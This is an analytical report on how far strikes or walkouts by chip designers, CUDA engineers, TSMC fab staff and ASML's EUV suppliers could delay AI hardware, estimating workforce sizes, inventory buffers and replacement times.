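OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip quickly, but less quickly than some comparisons suggest. OpenAI (2026) said in its June announcement that the chip took nine months from "initial design" to tape-out, and HotHardware compared this with the usual two to three years from concept to tape-out in *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. The nine months exclude work on the architecture. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out, which is the fairer number to compare with two to three years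 and is still much shorter.

### The larger teams behind OpenAI's small one

The team had 40 people in February 2025, up from about 20 only months earlier. It averaged fewer than 100 people over the project's 20 months, so it put in at most about 167 person-years of work (100 × 20 / 12). Nvidia's research and development staff put in that much every two days.

OpenAI's team of 100 did only part of the work, so its size doesn't show that 100 people can replace Nvidia. The team designed the accelerator, its memory system and the network that connects the chips. Broadcom, an American chip company, handled most of the physical design and dealt with manufacturing. Broadcom usually also supplies standard parts for a customer's chip, such as general-purpose processor cores, memory controllers and the circuits that connect the chip to the outside, according to 3DTested's *OpenAI and Broadcom to finalize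 custom AI processor in the coming months*. Broadcom's network switches link the finished chips, and Celestica contributed the boards and racks.

The team also relied on knowledge developed elsewhere. Its leader, Richard Ho, had helped run Google's chip program, and one of the team's main design tools, XLS, is open-source software that Google originally developed. OpenAI's models sped up writing the design code, but the physical design still depended heavily on Broadcom and on human engineers, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*.

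Building a satisfactory chip takes such people as well as money and determination. Reuters reported in 2025 that Microsoft and Meta had struggled for years to produce one. A single version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million to design, and the software and surrounding equipment could double that.

By most accounts Jalapeño is a good chip. OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues to test it in its laboratory, and they found that on several leading open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. They say first-generation chips are usually uncompetitive. But the published tests leave out the largest models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, and production will still be building up through 2027, according to Jon Peddie Research. In the near term OpenAI aims to install 100 megawatts of the chips, about 8% of the power planned for the Abilene campus.

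The chip also does less than OpenAI first intended. In early 2025 insiders described a chip that could both train and run models, but Jalapeño is only for running them. After about two years of work, the team had reduced OpenAI's future need for Nvidia's chips, but OpenAI still needs Nvidia and others for training.

A follow-up to Jalapeño might need at least 50 to 100 people if Broadcom kept working. Without a partner like Broadcom, it seems more likely to need several hundred. Broadcom's engineers may therefore have more leverage than OpenAI's, especially since Broadcom was also heavily involved in developing Google's TPU, according to Data Center Dynamics. If they refused to work, two of Nvidia's most serious competitors could fall behind at once, leaving OpenAI and Google more dependent on Nvidia. Marvell and a few others sell similar services, but a customer who switched partners midway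 would have to repeat much of the physical design.

### Synopsys and Cadence

Chip designers use software to simulate the logic, arrange the circuits and check the layout against the factory's rules, because nobody can place billions of transistors by hand. The two largest suppliers of this software are the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. OpenAI used existing tools of this kind alongside its own AI models.

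The chip industry could hardly design anything advanced without these tools, but the engineers who write them couldn't immediately stop chip design by striking, because tools that customers have already installed would keep working. Management at Synopsys or Cadence could refuse to renew a customer's license, and a government could order it to, but striking engineers couldn't block a renewal.

The engineers' absence would matter when a factory introduced a new manufacturing process, because the tools have to model the process's transistors and follow its design rules. Designers could keep using the old process in the meantime, so a strike at these two companies would probably take a year or more to affect the chips on sale, and longer to affect the models trained on them.

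### What CUDA consists of

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. The name now covers several layers of software. A researcher who wants to multiply two large tables of numbers, the commonest operation in a language model, may write a single line of code and rely on all of them:

- *Frameworks* such as PyTorch let the researcher describe a model without knowing how the chip works. PyTorch passes most of the work down to other software.
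- *Math libraries* contain ready-made routines for common operations. Nvidia's engineers tune them for each new chip. The one that multiplies tables is called cuBLAS.
- *Communication libraries* move numbers between chips when the model is too large for one of them. Nvidia's is called NCCL.
- *The compiler and driver* turn programs into instructions for the chip and load them. Engineers need the compiler when they write their own kernels for operations that no library handles well.

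A rival has to match all these layers, and its software must be fast as well as correct. If a model runs on another company's chip at a third of the speed the hardware allows, the customer needs three times as many chips. Rare errors are worse because they may appear only after weeks of training. OpenAI's engineers had great trouble finding the faulty summation function in PyTorch during the GPT-4.5 run, even though they were using the most widely tested combination of chips and software. On a less common chip, fewer people would have encountered the same fault before them.

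Developers' habit of using CUDA also matters. Nvidia counts more than 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools, and about 6,000 applications that support its chips. Universities teach CUDA, and most published AI code is written for it. Few of these developers could write a fast kernel themselves, so they depend on Nvidia's libraries.

The cost of leaving CUDA is mostly for rewriting and testing software, and it is about the same whether a company has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Suppose the work takes 50 engineers one year, at $1 million each. That $50 million is 0.5% of the annual computing budget of a laboratory that spends $10 billion, but ten times the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million. The few frontier laboratories, which matter most to the political question, are therefore the least locked in to CUDA.

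### Companies that work without CUDA

Google is the clearest example of a frontier laboratory that can do without CUDA completely, because it trains its Gemini models on TPUs with its own compiler and framework. But Google began using TPUs in 2015 and had years to find the faults while it still had other chips to fall back on, so we can't infer from its experience how fast another company could switch in an emergency. Anthropic spreads its risk by using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. If Nvidia's software engineers walked out, Anthropic could move some of its work to the Google and Amazon chips, but only as much as those chips could handle.

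OpenAI has shown that getting an existing model to run on a new chip can be quick. Its engineers got the open models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 working on its Jalapeño chip in the two months between the first samples and a conference in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. They had help from OpenAI's own AI models and worked beside the chip's designers, so a customer with neither advantage would need longer.

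AMD has copied CUDA's structure most closely. Its software, ROCm, has counterparts to Nvidia's compiler and libraries, and its programming language is so similar that a tool can translate much CUDA code automatically. PyTorch also runs on ROCm. By August 2026 Shan and colleagues could test AMD's chips alongside Nvidia's and Google's on leading open models, and Ho named AMD among OpenAI's suppliers. So ROCm was good enough for running models. Training a frontier model is harder, and there is much less public evidence of ROCm being used for it than of CUDA or Google's software.

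China's loss of access to Nvidia's chips is the closest example of what a strike at Nvidia would do. In August 2022, the American government restricted sales of Nvidia's best accelerators, the A100 and H100, to Chinese customers. It extended the restrictions to more chips in October 2023 and to the weaker H20 in April 2025. By January 2026, Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data-center chips.

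DeepSeek had a strong reason to leave CUDA, and its V4 model, released in April 2026, supports Huawei's chips. But if ChinaTalk is right that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips to train V4, one of China's best laboratories still relied on Nvidia for training when V4 came out, 44 months after the first restrictions.

Under the restrictions, Chinese companies could still buy weaker Nvidia chips for much of that time, and they could keep using the chips they already owned and the software that ran on them. A complete refusal might have forced DeepSeek to change sooner. Still, the case shows that replacing Nvidia for training is hard and that a laboratory can keep working for a long time without new supplies. Nvidia argues that its exclusion has helped its competitors gain more customers and developers. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a long refusal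 gives customers a reason to pay for alternatives.

### How long AI could do without the designers

If every chip designer at Nvidia resigned tomorrow, existing accelerators would keep working, and factories could keep making more from the finished designs, so the number in use would still grow. Today's models could run for years, as long as technicians repaired the machines.

Losing Nvidia's chip designers would delay the next generation of chips. Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, was due to begin production shipments in the second half of Nvidia's 2027 fiscal year, which runs from late July 2026 to the end of January 2027. Suppose Rubin's designers leave once it is in production, and the next generation is due 12 months later. If Nvidia needs 12 months to assemble a new team, and that team starts from scratch and works as fast as OpenAI's, the replacement time is 12 + 20 = 32 months. The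 next generation would then arrive 32 − 12 = 20 months late. The delay would be shorter if the old team left usable code, and longer if Nvidia could not hire people as good as OpenAI's.

A 20-month delay would be expensive. Nvidia claims that Rubin cuts the cost of producing a token by up to 90% compared with Blackwell. If Rubin's successor only halved that cost, customers would still pay twice what they had planned for the same work during the delay. They could buy from AMD or use Google's chips instead, so the delay would hurt Nvidia more than AI as a whole. To hold back the whole field, designers at all these companies would have to refuse to work at the same time, and keep refusing for more than a year before any shortages began.

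Losing the CUDA engineers could cause trouble sooner. Software that Nvidia has already released keeps working, and a laboratory can avoid new versions during a training run. The laboratory's own engineers can also repair the open-source parts, including PyTorch and NCCL. They can't repair cuBLAS or most of the compiler, because Nvidia doesn't publish that code, so they would have to work around any faults in it. Such faults should be rare on chips that have been in service for two years, and a laboratory could continue for years without the CUDA engineers.

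The buffer is much shorter for new chips. Every generation needs newly tuned libraries, and customers find many of the faults in the first months of use. If the CUDA engineers left just as Rubin reached data centers, laboratories might get far less performance from it than they had paid for. The laboratories' own kernel specialists would recover part of the difference, and some of Nvidia's managers and hardware engineers could help. Customers would still have their Blackwell machines, whose software already works.

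## The workforce and know-how of leading-edge chip factories

Nvidia's chip designs have to be manufactured, and TSMC's fabs make nearly all of the best accelerators. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for advanced chips at more than 90%. If the people in those fabs stopped working, data centers would run short of new accelerators within months, much sooner than if chip designers did.

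There are a great many of these people, however. TSMC's sustainability report gives 90,557 permanent employees at the end of 2025:

| Job type | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 9,582 | 10.6% |
| Professionals | 44,690 | 49.4% |
| Assistant engineers and clerks | 11,368 | 12.6% |
| Technicians | 24,917 | 27.5% |

The professionals are presumably mostly engineers, with some accountants and lawyers. About half of all employees have a master's degree, and 86.4% of all employees (78,207) work in Taiwan.

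Few people leave TSMC. Turnover was 2.9% in 2025, and the average employee had been there for 8.9 years, according to its annual report. The company hired 9,225 people that year and its headcount grew by 6,732, so about 2,500 left. Even if all of them had been engineers, it would take 18 years at that rate for the number of engineers who had left to match TSMC's current professional staff.

The job types don't show how many people do research. TSMC's central research organization develops new processes and packaging, while engineers at the individual fabs improve the processes already in use. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the company expected to house more than 7,000 research engineers at the center it opened in Hsinchu in 2023. The total may be well above 7,000, because this planned figure leaves out research at the fabs.

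### How many people work on the newest processes

Probably 35,000 to 55,000 of TSMC's staff, including researchers, work on processes of 7 nanometers and below. (The nanometers are now only names for successive generations.) TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from these processes, and the same share of its staff would be about 67,000 people. The actual number is probably lower because an advanced wafer sells for several times as much as an older one but doesn't need several times as many people.

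TSMC's Arizona campus offers the best evidence of how many people a single fab needs. The company expects the first three phases to create 6,000 direct jobs, or about 2,000 per fab, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that TSMC already employed more than 3,500 people in Arizona in December 2026, when one fab was producing chips and the second was still having machines installed. A fab of that size therefore probably needs 2,000 to 3,000 people. TSMC's largest sites in Taiwan are several times bigger.

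SK Hynix, a leading supplier of the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators, had roughly 33,000 employees in South Korea in 2025, but many of them made ordinary memory chips or flash storage. If a third worked on high-bandwidth memory, that would be about 11,000 people. Samsung and the American company Micron also make high-bandwidth memory, so a walkout at SK Hynix would cause a shortage but not end the supply.

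TSMC does much of the advanced packaging itself, placing the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a common base. It doesn't publish how many people do this work. If they were a tenth of its staff, there would be about 9,000. Outside packaging companies employ people with similar skills, though they would need time to learn TSMC's methods.

### What the engineers do

A wafer for an advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Machines add thin layers of material, print patterns on them and etch away the parts that aren't wanted. They repeat this dozens of times, building the transistors first and then the wiring above them. Four kinds of engineer keep the process under control:

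- *Module engineers* look after one kind of step, such as etching or polishing. They set its recipe, which specifies temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times.
- *Equipment engineers* maintain the machines and try to make supposedly identical machines behave alike. Service engineers from ASML and other suppliers help them.
- *Process-integration engineers* are responsible for the whole sequence and check that a change in one step doesn't spoil another.
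- *Yield engineers* use inspection images, electrical tests and machine records to find out why some chips don't work.

Technicians carry out routine maintenance, monitor production and look after the pipes that deliver gases and chemicals.

Every wafer passes through every module many times, so a fab needs all of them to run. Suppose a fab has 2,500 employees, half of them professionals. If about a hundred of those professionals specialize in etching and they all leave, the fab will have to stop when its etching machines break or drift out of adjustment. But TSMC could send etching engineers from its other fabs. Patel and colleagues note that no two of its Taiwanese fabs are more than three hours apart by car. The departures would therefore stop the fab only if the etching engineers at the other fabs also refused to work there.

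### From a defect to a new recipe

A hypothetical defect helps show which parts of this work people can write down. An inspection machine detects tiny short circuits in one wiring layer, near the edge of some wafers. A yield engineer compares the wafers' histories and finds that nearly all the bad ones went through the same etching machine. Software can do most of this comparison.

The machine's sensor readings are within their limits, but a module engineer remembers a similar pattern from two years earlier, when residue built up inside a machine and flaked off as it cooled between batches. Nobody recorded that case under "short circuits", because the flakes had caused a different fault. The equipment engineer opens the machine and finds a thin deposit on a part that had passed its last inspection.

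The module engineer suggests etching for two seconds longer to clear away any material the flakes have shielded. The process-integration engineer objects that this would cut deeper into the layer below, which might make some chips fail after a year in a data center. They decide instead to clean the machine more often and warm it up before each batch. They run half of a test batch with the old recipe and half with the new one, wait several weeks for the electrical results, and copy the new recipe to the other machines.

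The new recipe is easy to copy, but it takes tacit knowledge to notice that two different-looking faults might have the same cause, and to know which tempting repair would do harm later. A replacement engineer with the same files might still solve the problem, but only after testing several wrong explanations, each of which could take weeks.

TSMC tries to record more of what its engineers know. Between 2013 and the end of 2025, they registered 629,215 trade secrets in an internal system, including 154,595 in 2025 alone. The company uses AI tools to make these records more useful, and they would help a great deal if someone else had to take over. But in TSMC's own training model, 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and only 10% from formal education and training.

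### How a fab learns to make working chips

Engineers usually describe a fab's progress by the number of harmful defects per square centimeter. If the defects fall at random, the yield is

*Y* = *e*^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the chip in square centimeters and *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter. A chip twice as large is more likely to contain a defect, so large chips have lower yields.

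The number of defects falls as the fab gains experience. Suppose it falls by 20% each time the total number of wafers processed doubles, starting from 0.50 after 10,000 wafers. The table compares a 1-square-centimeter phone chip with an 8-square-centimeter accelerator chip, which is close to the largest that current machines can print in one piece.

| Wafers processed | Defects per cm² | Yield of phone chip | Yield of accelerator chip |
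|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 61% | 2% |
| 40,000 | 0.32 | 73% | 8% |
| 160,000 | 0.20 | 81% | 19% |
| 640,000 | 0.13 | 88% | 35% |

A wafer has room for about 65 of the large chips. The number that work rises from one or two at the start to about 23 by the end, with the same machines. Designers include spare circuits in real accelerators to tolerate some defects, so more of them can be sold than the table suggests.

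The curve falls only when someone finds the cause of a defect and changes a recipe, as in the etching example. If inexperienced replacements let the defect density rise from 0.13 back to 0.20, the phone chip's yield would fall only from 88% to about 82%, but the accelerator's would fall from 35% to about 20%. The fab would then produce over 40% fewer working accelerators from the same number of wafers. Losing experienced staff would therefore reduce the supply of AI chips much more than that of phone chips.

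Losing experienced workers was already hurting chip factories a generation ago. Nile Hatch and Jeffrey Dyer found in *Human Capital and Learning as a Source of Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2004) that chip manufacturers with high turnover did significantly worse than their rivals. Those that chose their staff carefully and trained them well learned faster. Hiring people with experience elsewhere in the industry slowed learning, which suggests that much of what they knew applied only to their old factory.

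If that still holds, TSMC could not replace its engineers simply by hiring from Samsung or Intel. But the result is a correlation, and badly run factories may both learn slowly and drive people away. Modern fabs also record far more data and automate more of the work than the ones Hatch and Dyer studied.

### Arizona as a test of moving know-how

TSMC had trouble moving its methods to America the first time it tried. In 1996 it decided to set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington State, with three of its customers. It took four years to get the fab running normally, and even then profit margins on identical products were 20% to 25% lower than in Taiwan, as Patel and colleagues recount. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said the company had run into problems with costs, people and culture.

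TSMC prepared more thoroughly for Arizona. After announcing the project in 2020, it recruited American engineers and sent hundreds of them to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to learn in a working fab. It also sent experienced Taiwanese engineers to Phoenix, typically for about three years. Press reports in 2024 put the staff there at about 2,200, about half of them from Taiwan. The first fab relied mainly on the engineers from Taiwan when it began volume production, according to World Journal's Chinese-language article *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* (2026).

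The first machines arrived at TSMC's Arizona site in December 2022, and volume production began in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC's managers told a visiting Taiwanese official that they were surprised by how smoothly the trial run had gone. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that the site made a profit of NT$16.14 billion ($514 million) in 2025, its first full year of production.

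Yields also seem good, though all the figures come from TSMC's executives. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who led the Arizona subsidiary, said early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. In 2025 TSMC said only that the yield was "comparable". In July 2026 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the yield was no worse than at the flagship fab in Taiwan, according to Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, citing a Reuters interview.

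Patel and colleagues give two reasons not to read too much into Cassidy's four points. Engineers in Taiwan had been making chips with the 4-nanometer process in volume for more than two years, so the process was already well tuned when Arizona received it. Arizona was also at first mostly making chips of about 1 square centimeter, while one of the fabs in Taiwan was making Nvidia chips nearly eight times as large. Under the yield formula, if Arizona had 0.20 defects per square centimeter and Taiwan had only 0.13, Arizona's small chips would still have a yield of 82%, compared with 35% for Taiwan's large ones. TSMC may have allowed for chip size, but it hasn't published the data outsiders would need to check.

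Even if the yields are as good as TSMC says, staffing the Arizona plant was easier than replacing a workforce on strike would be. The experienced workers wanted the transfer to succeed and worked beside the newcomers for years. Arizona shows that a company can teach its methods to a new workforce in about two to four years, but this helps an employer only if its old workforce is willing to do the teaching.

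TSMC's Arizona fab still depends on Taiwan, and some of the know-how that keeps it running belongs to people outside its headcount. TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan and moves them abroad later, and the American fab relies largely on engineering and suppliers in Asia. It buys its gases from an outside company, Linde, whereas TSMC runs its own gas plant in Taiwan. In 2025, an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars.

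TSMC is now training more Americans. Equipment and process technicians are paid while they train for 18 to 24 months, and a new course for manufacturing specialists takes 11 weeks. By the end of 2025, the apprenticeship program had trained about 130 people. According to World Journal, training capacity is too small for the six fabs then planned. TSMC has also had trouble getting visas for workers from abroad. If its engineers in Taiwan refused to work, the Americans could probably keep a mature process running for some time, but they couldn't take over the much larger fabs in Taiwan.

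### Know-how that left with people

Liang Mong-song's career suggests that one person can speed up a company's progress. He was a senior research director at TSMC until 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued him, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In October 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China.

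SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometer chips about two years after Liang arrived. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, he wrote that his team had developed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometers, in about three years, and that this would normally take a decade or more. He ultimately stayed. By 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights had found a chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometer-class process, even though American pressure had kept SMIC from buying EUV machines.

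A leader like Liang can save years of experiments because he knows which approaches have already failed. But he was describing the work of more than 2,000 engineers, who already had a factory and equipment. SMIC was also still about four years behind TSMC, which had begun producing comparable 16-nanometer chips in 2015 and 7-nanometer chips in 2018. Outsiders don't know SMIC's yields, so they can't tell how much of the know-how SMIC acquired.

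In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people who had worked at TSMC in a case over confidential documents about its 2-nanometer process. They said one of them had left for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, and had persuaded two former colleagues to give him the information. He allegedly wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy them for 2-nanometer production. Prosecutors asked for prison terms of up to 14 years, and in December 2025 they also charged the subsidiary.

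The files may have helped a supplier improve one kind of machine, but they would not have enabled it to run a fab. The law behind the case matters more here. Taiwan's National Security Act protects the know-how for making chips of 14 nanometers and below, and employees who take such secrets to a foreign company risk prison. This shrinks the outside pool, since a rival can't freely hire a team from TSMC and have it reproduce the process. The law doesn't stop anyone from refusing to work, because that doesn't reveal any secrets.

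### How long chips would last without the factory staff

TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, or 1.25 million a month. If each spent three months in production, its fabs held about 3.75 million unfinished wafers at any time. This large stock can serve as a buffer only if workers are there to finish it. After some steps, a wafer must go on to the next within hours or its surface begins to react with the air, so if everyone walked out at once, part of the stock would be scrap within a day.

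A fab is highly automated, but without people to clear faults, a production line would probably stop within hours or days. TSMC has long relied heavily on manual work to recover after earthquakes, so it recently developed a transport system that detects problems and restarts more of the work automatically.

The useful buffer is the stock of finished chips. These may be waiting for packaging, on their way to a server maker, or in a customer's warehouse. One to three months' supply is a plausible figure for accelerators, whose buyers take them almost as fast as TSMC can make them. The following estimates are rough, and they assume that every leading-edge fab in Taiwan is affected:

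| Who stops work | Buffer | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians only | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 12 months |
| Half the staff in every group | Some output continues | 6 to 18 months |
| All fab staff | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 years |
| Central researchers only | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 5 years |

If only technicians left, engineers and managers could do some of their work and train newcomers. New operators might be useful after an 11-week course, but people who can repair the machines need much longer to train. If half the staff left, TSMC could close some fabs and move the remaining people to those that make accelerators.

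A complete walkout would be much worse. The machines and files would still be there, which would save the installation time that was needed in Arizona, but nobody would be left to teach the replacements. There also aren't enough experienced people to hire. TSMC normally recruits from fields such as physics, materials science and mechanical engineering and trains people itself. It planned to hire 8,000 employees in 2026 (Chang and Huang, *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026*, 2026). Even at its 2025 pace of about 9,200 a year, replacing the 44,690 professionals would take nearly five years, though TSMC could restart the most important fabs sooner. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, already worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave too few engineers and technicians (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%*, 2026).

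If replacement took 36 months and the buffer lasted 2 months, the world would lose 34 months of TSMC's leading-edge output from Taiwan, or somewhat less if yields recovered gradually. Patel and colleagues think restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades, but they seem to mean losing the factories and suppliers as well as the staff. Customers could turn to Samsung and Intel, but they would first have to redesign their chips for a different process, which could take a year or more, and neither company has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC.

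The central researchers are a smaller group, perhaps 7,000 people, and a strike by them would barely affect current production. TSMC began making 2-nanometer chips in volume in 2025 and was still developing the next two processes. A strike would delay those processes, but the fabs would keep making current chips, probably with improving yields.

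## ASML and the makers of extreme ultraviolet machines

TSMC prints the finest patterns on its newest chips with ASML's EUV machines, which cost about $250 million each, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report records sales of 48 EUV machines that year, up from 44 in 2024.

Chipmakers need these machines because light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features. The smallest feature a machine can print is

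*CD* = *k*₁ × λ / *NA*

where λ is the wavelength, *NA* (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process. The best machines of the previous type use light of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35. With a *k*₁ of 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 gets down to about 12, and ASML's newest model, with an aperture of 0.55, to about 7. Chipmakers can reach smaller sizes with the older machines by printing one layer in several passes, but this adds steps and defects.

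### How the machine works

1. *Droplets.* A nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. Each is roughly a third as wide as a human hair.
2. *Laser pulses.* A weak pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. A much stronger one turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons.
3. *Light.* The plasma, at around 200,000 degrees Celsius, gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers it. Hydrogen flows through the chamber to keep tin off the mirror.
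4. *Mask.* More mirrors shape the beam and send it to the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The mask is also a mirror, with light-absorbing material wherever the pattern should be dark.
5. *Shrinking.* A further set of mirrors reduces the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating.
6. *Wafer stage.* A moving table carries the wafer under the beam, in step with the mask, and the machine prints one chip area after another. A second table meanwhile holds the next wafer for measurement.

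The current standard model handles 220 wafers an hour and must line up each layer with the one below to within a few nanometers. ASML says a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter.

The machine uses mirrors throughout because glass absorbs EUV light, as does air. Each mirror has dozens of extremely thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70% of the light, so only 0.70¹¹ ≈ 2% is left after 11 reflections. If slightly worse workmanship or a film of dirt cut each mirror's reflectivity to 68%, the wafer would receive 27% less light, and the machine would have to run more slowly. A replacement crew could therefore come very close to the old standard at every step and still build a much worse machine.

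### The companies behind the hard parts

Trumpf, a family-owned German company, makes the laser, which has over 450,000 parts and amplifies weak pulses by a factor of more than 10,000. Trumpf had about 18,000 employees in 2025, but most of them work on machines for cutting and welding metal and on other industrial lasers.

ASML's Cymer unit in San Diego develops the light source, which has to hit every tin droplet twice and withstand the spray. Cymer had somewhat more than 1,000 employees when ASML bought it in 2013, and its staff are now included in ASML's headcount.

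The mirrors come from Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML owns a minority stake. If one of its best mirrors were the size of Germany, the largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter high. Polishing, coating and measuring a mirror takes months. Zeiss SMT has roughly 8,000 employees, some of whom make optics for older machines.

ASML designs and assembles the whole machine and writes the software that controls it, but about 80% of the machine's parts by cost come from suppliers. ASML has around 900 suppliers of parts and modules. For many parts it follows "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying from one company while a second knows how to make the part. ASML says a second source is often too expensive for EUV components.

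ASML has no substitute for Zeiss, which makes its optics. ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss could not make them for a long period. A few thousand optics workers in southern Germany could therefore stop ASML from completing new machines once it had used up the mirrors already in its factories. They could stop the machines that chipmakers already have only by withholding spare mirrors.

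### ASML's staff and the cuts of 2026

ASML had more than 44,000 full-time-equivalent employees at the end of 2025. More than 16,000 (about 36%) worked in research and development, and around 10,000 (23%) worked in customer support. The remaining 18,000 or so assembled machines, bought parts, sold products and ran the company.

ASML says engineers with the right skills are scarce and rarely found in other industries, and that new staff take longer to learn the job as the machines become more complex. Yet 52% of its employees had been there for less than five years. Most of them must have joined after the first commercial EUV chips came out in 2019. The company can evidently train thousands of newcomers while increasing output, as long as experienced colleagues stay to teach them.

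ASML can lose knowledge of how its machines work when engineers leave. Nearly all the PAS 5500 machines, which it introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use, and the company wants to keep them running until at least 2035. One obstacle is that engineers who know them are retiring. ASML has had to recover documentation and reverse-engineer parts of a machine it designed itself.

In January 2026, during a sales boom, ASML told its employees that it expected a net reduction of about 1,700 positions, mostly in the Netherlands and some in the United States (ASML, 2026). That is about 4% of its staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs to Reduce Management Layers* (2026). The chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called it the hardest decision his management team had ever made (van Gerven, *ASML cuts 1,700 leadership roles to declutter*, 2026). The European Union agency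 Eurofound lists the end of 2026 as the planned completion date.

The cuts fall mainly on leadership roles in the technology and IT departments. Engineers had complained that slow procedures kept them from engineering. ASML planned to create new engineering jobs at the same time, and expected to keep hiring in manufacturing, customer support and sales. So the company seems to think it can spare people who coordinate the work more easily than people who design, build or repair machines. The cuts are also modest compared with normal turnover, since about 1,800 people leave ASML in an ordinary year at its attrition rate of 4.1%.

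The reorganization could still make ASML more vulnerable to a strike. Most technology engineers used to move between projects, and under the new plan most will stay with one product and one module. They should get to know their module better, but fewer may be able to cover for a missing colleague elsewhere. ASML will also have fewer managers who came up through engineering, the people a company would call on first if its engineers walked out.

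### How many people have EUV skills

No company publishes the number of people who work on EUV. The table gives rough estimates.

| Group | People with EUV-specific skills |
|---|---|
| ASML research and development, including Cymer | 6,000–9,000 |
| ASML factories | 2,000–4,000 |
| ASML customer support | 2,000–4,000 |
| Zeiss SMT | 3,000–5,000 |
| Trumpf | 1,000–2,000 |
| Total | 14,000–24,000 |

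EUV brings in nearly half of ASML's revenue from new machines, so the first row is based on the assumption that about 40% to 55% of its researchers work on EUV. The share of customer support staff who work on EUV should be lower, because ASML has thousands of older machines in service and only about 300 EUV machines, though each EUV machine needs far more attention. The figures for Zeiss and Trumpf are the weakest, since they are based only on each company's size and other products. The total leaves out hundreds of smaller suppliers and the engineers who run the machines at TSMC and other chipmakers.

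Most of these people know only one part of the machine. Surely far fewer, perhaps a few hundred, understand how the light source, optics, stages and software affect one another. ASML told Reuters that it gives only selected employees access to its EUV know-how, which protects its secrets but also keeps this group small.

ASML also has few people with EUV experience to hire from outside. If 7,500 researchers work on EUV and 4.1% leave each year, that is about 300 people a year, some of whom retire. ASML has no direct competitor in EUV to hire from. Canon and Nikon make older types of lithography machine, and their engineers would know a good deal about stages and alignment but much less about tin plasma or mirrors for EUV light.

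### What service engineers do

A new EUV machine arrives at the customer's fab in pieces. Service engineers assemble it, connect it to power, cooling and gas supplies, and align it. To deliver sooner, ASML now does part of the final testing for some customers at the fab instead of in its own factory, so the last stage of production also depends on service engineers.

Once the machine is running, the engineers carry out planned maintenance and diagnose faults. If the wafers begin to receive too little light, the laser may have lost power, the droplets may be arriving slightly off target, or tin may have built up on the collector. Each fault needs a different repair, and opening the machine for the wrong one wastes a day or more because the engineers have to restore the vacuum and check the alignment afterwards. First-line engineers handle familiar faults and pass harder ones to second-line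 specialists, who can consult the designers in Veldhoven or San Diego.

Service engineers also replace parts that wear out, such as the droplet nozzle and the collector. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that customers and its own factories return, so the supply of spares depends partly on the people in its repair centers.

Upgrades are the third part of the job. In 2025 ASML's engineers upgraded machines already in fabs to match the current 0.33-aperture model, which handles 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. Upgrading eight machines adds 480 wafers an hour, as much as three more of the old model would. A fab that received no new machines could therefore still expand its capacity for a while if the service engineers kept working.

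### How long the machines would run without them

Export controls have limited ASML's service in China since 2022, but they offer only indirect evidence. The American rules limit how US citizens and residents can support advanced Chinese fabs, even on machines made outside the US. ASML's other staff can still do some service work there, although the company needs licenses for some products. Chinese customers still accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, so the company was far from leaving China.

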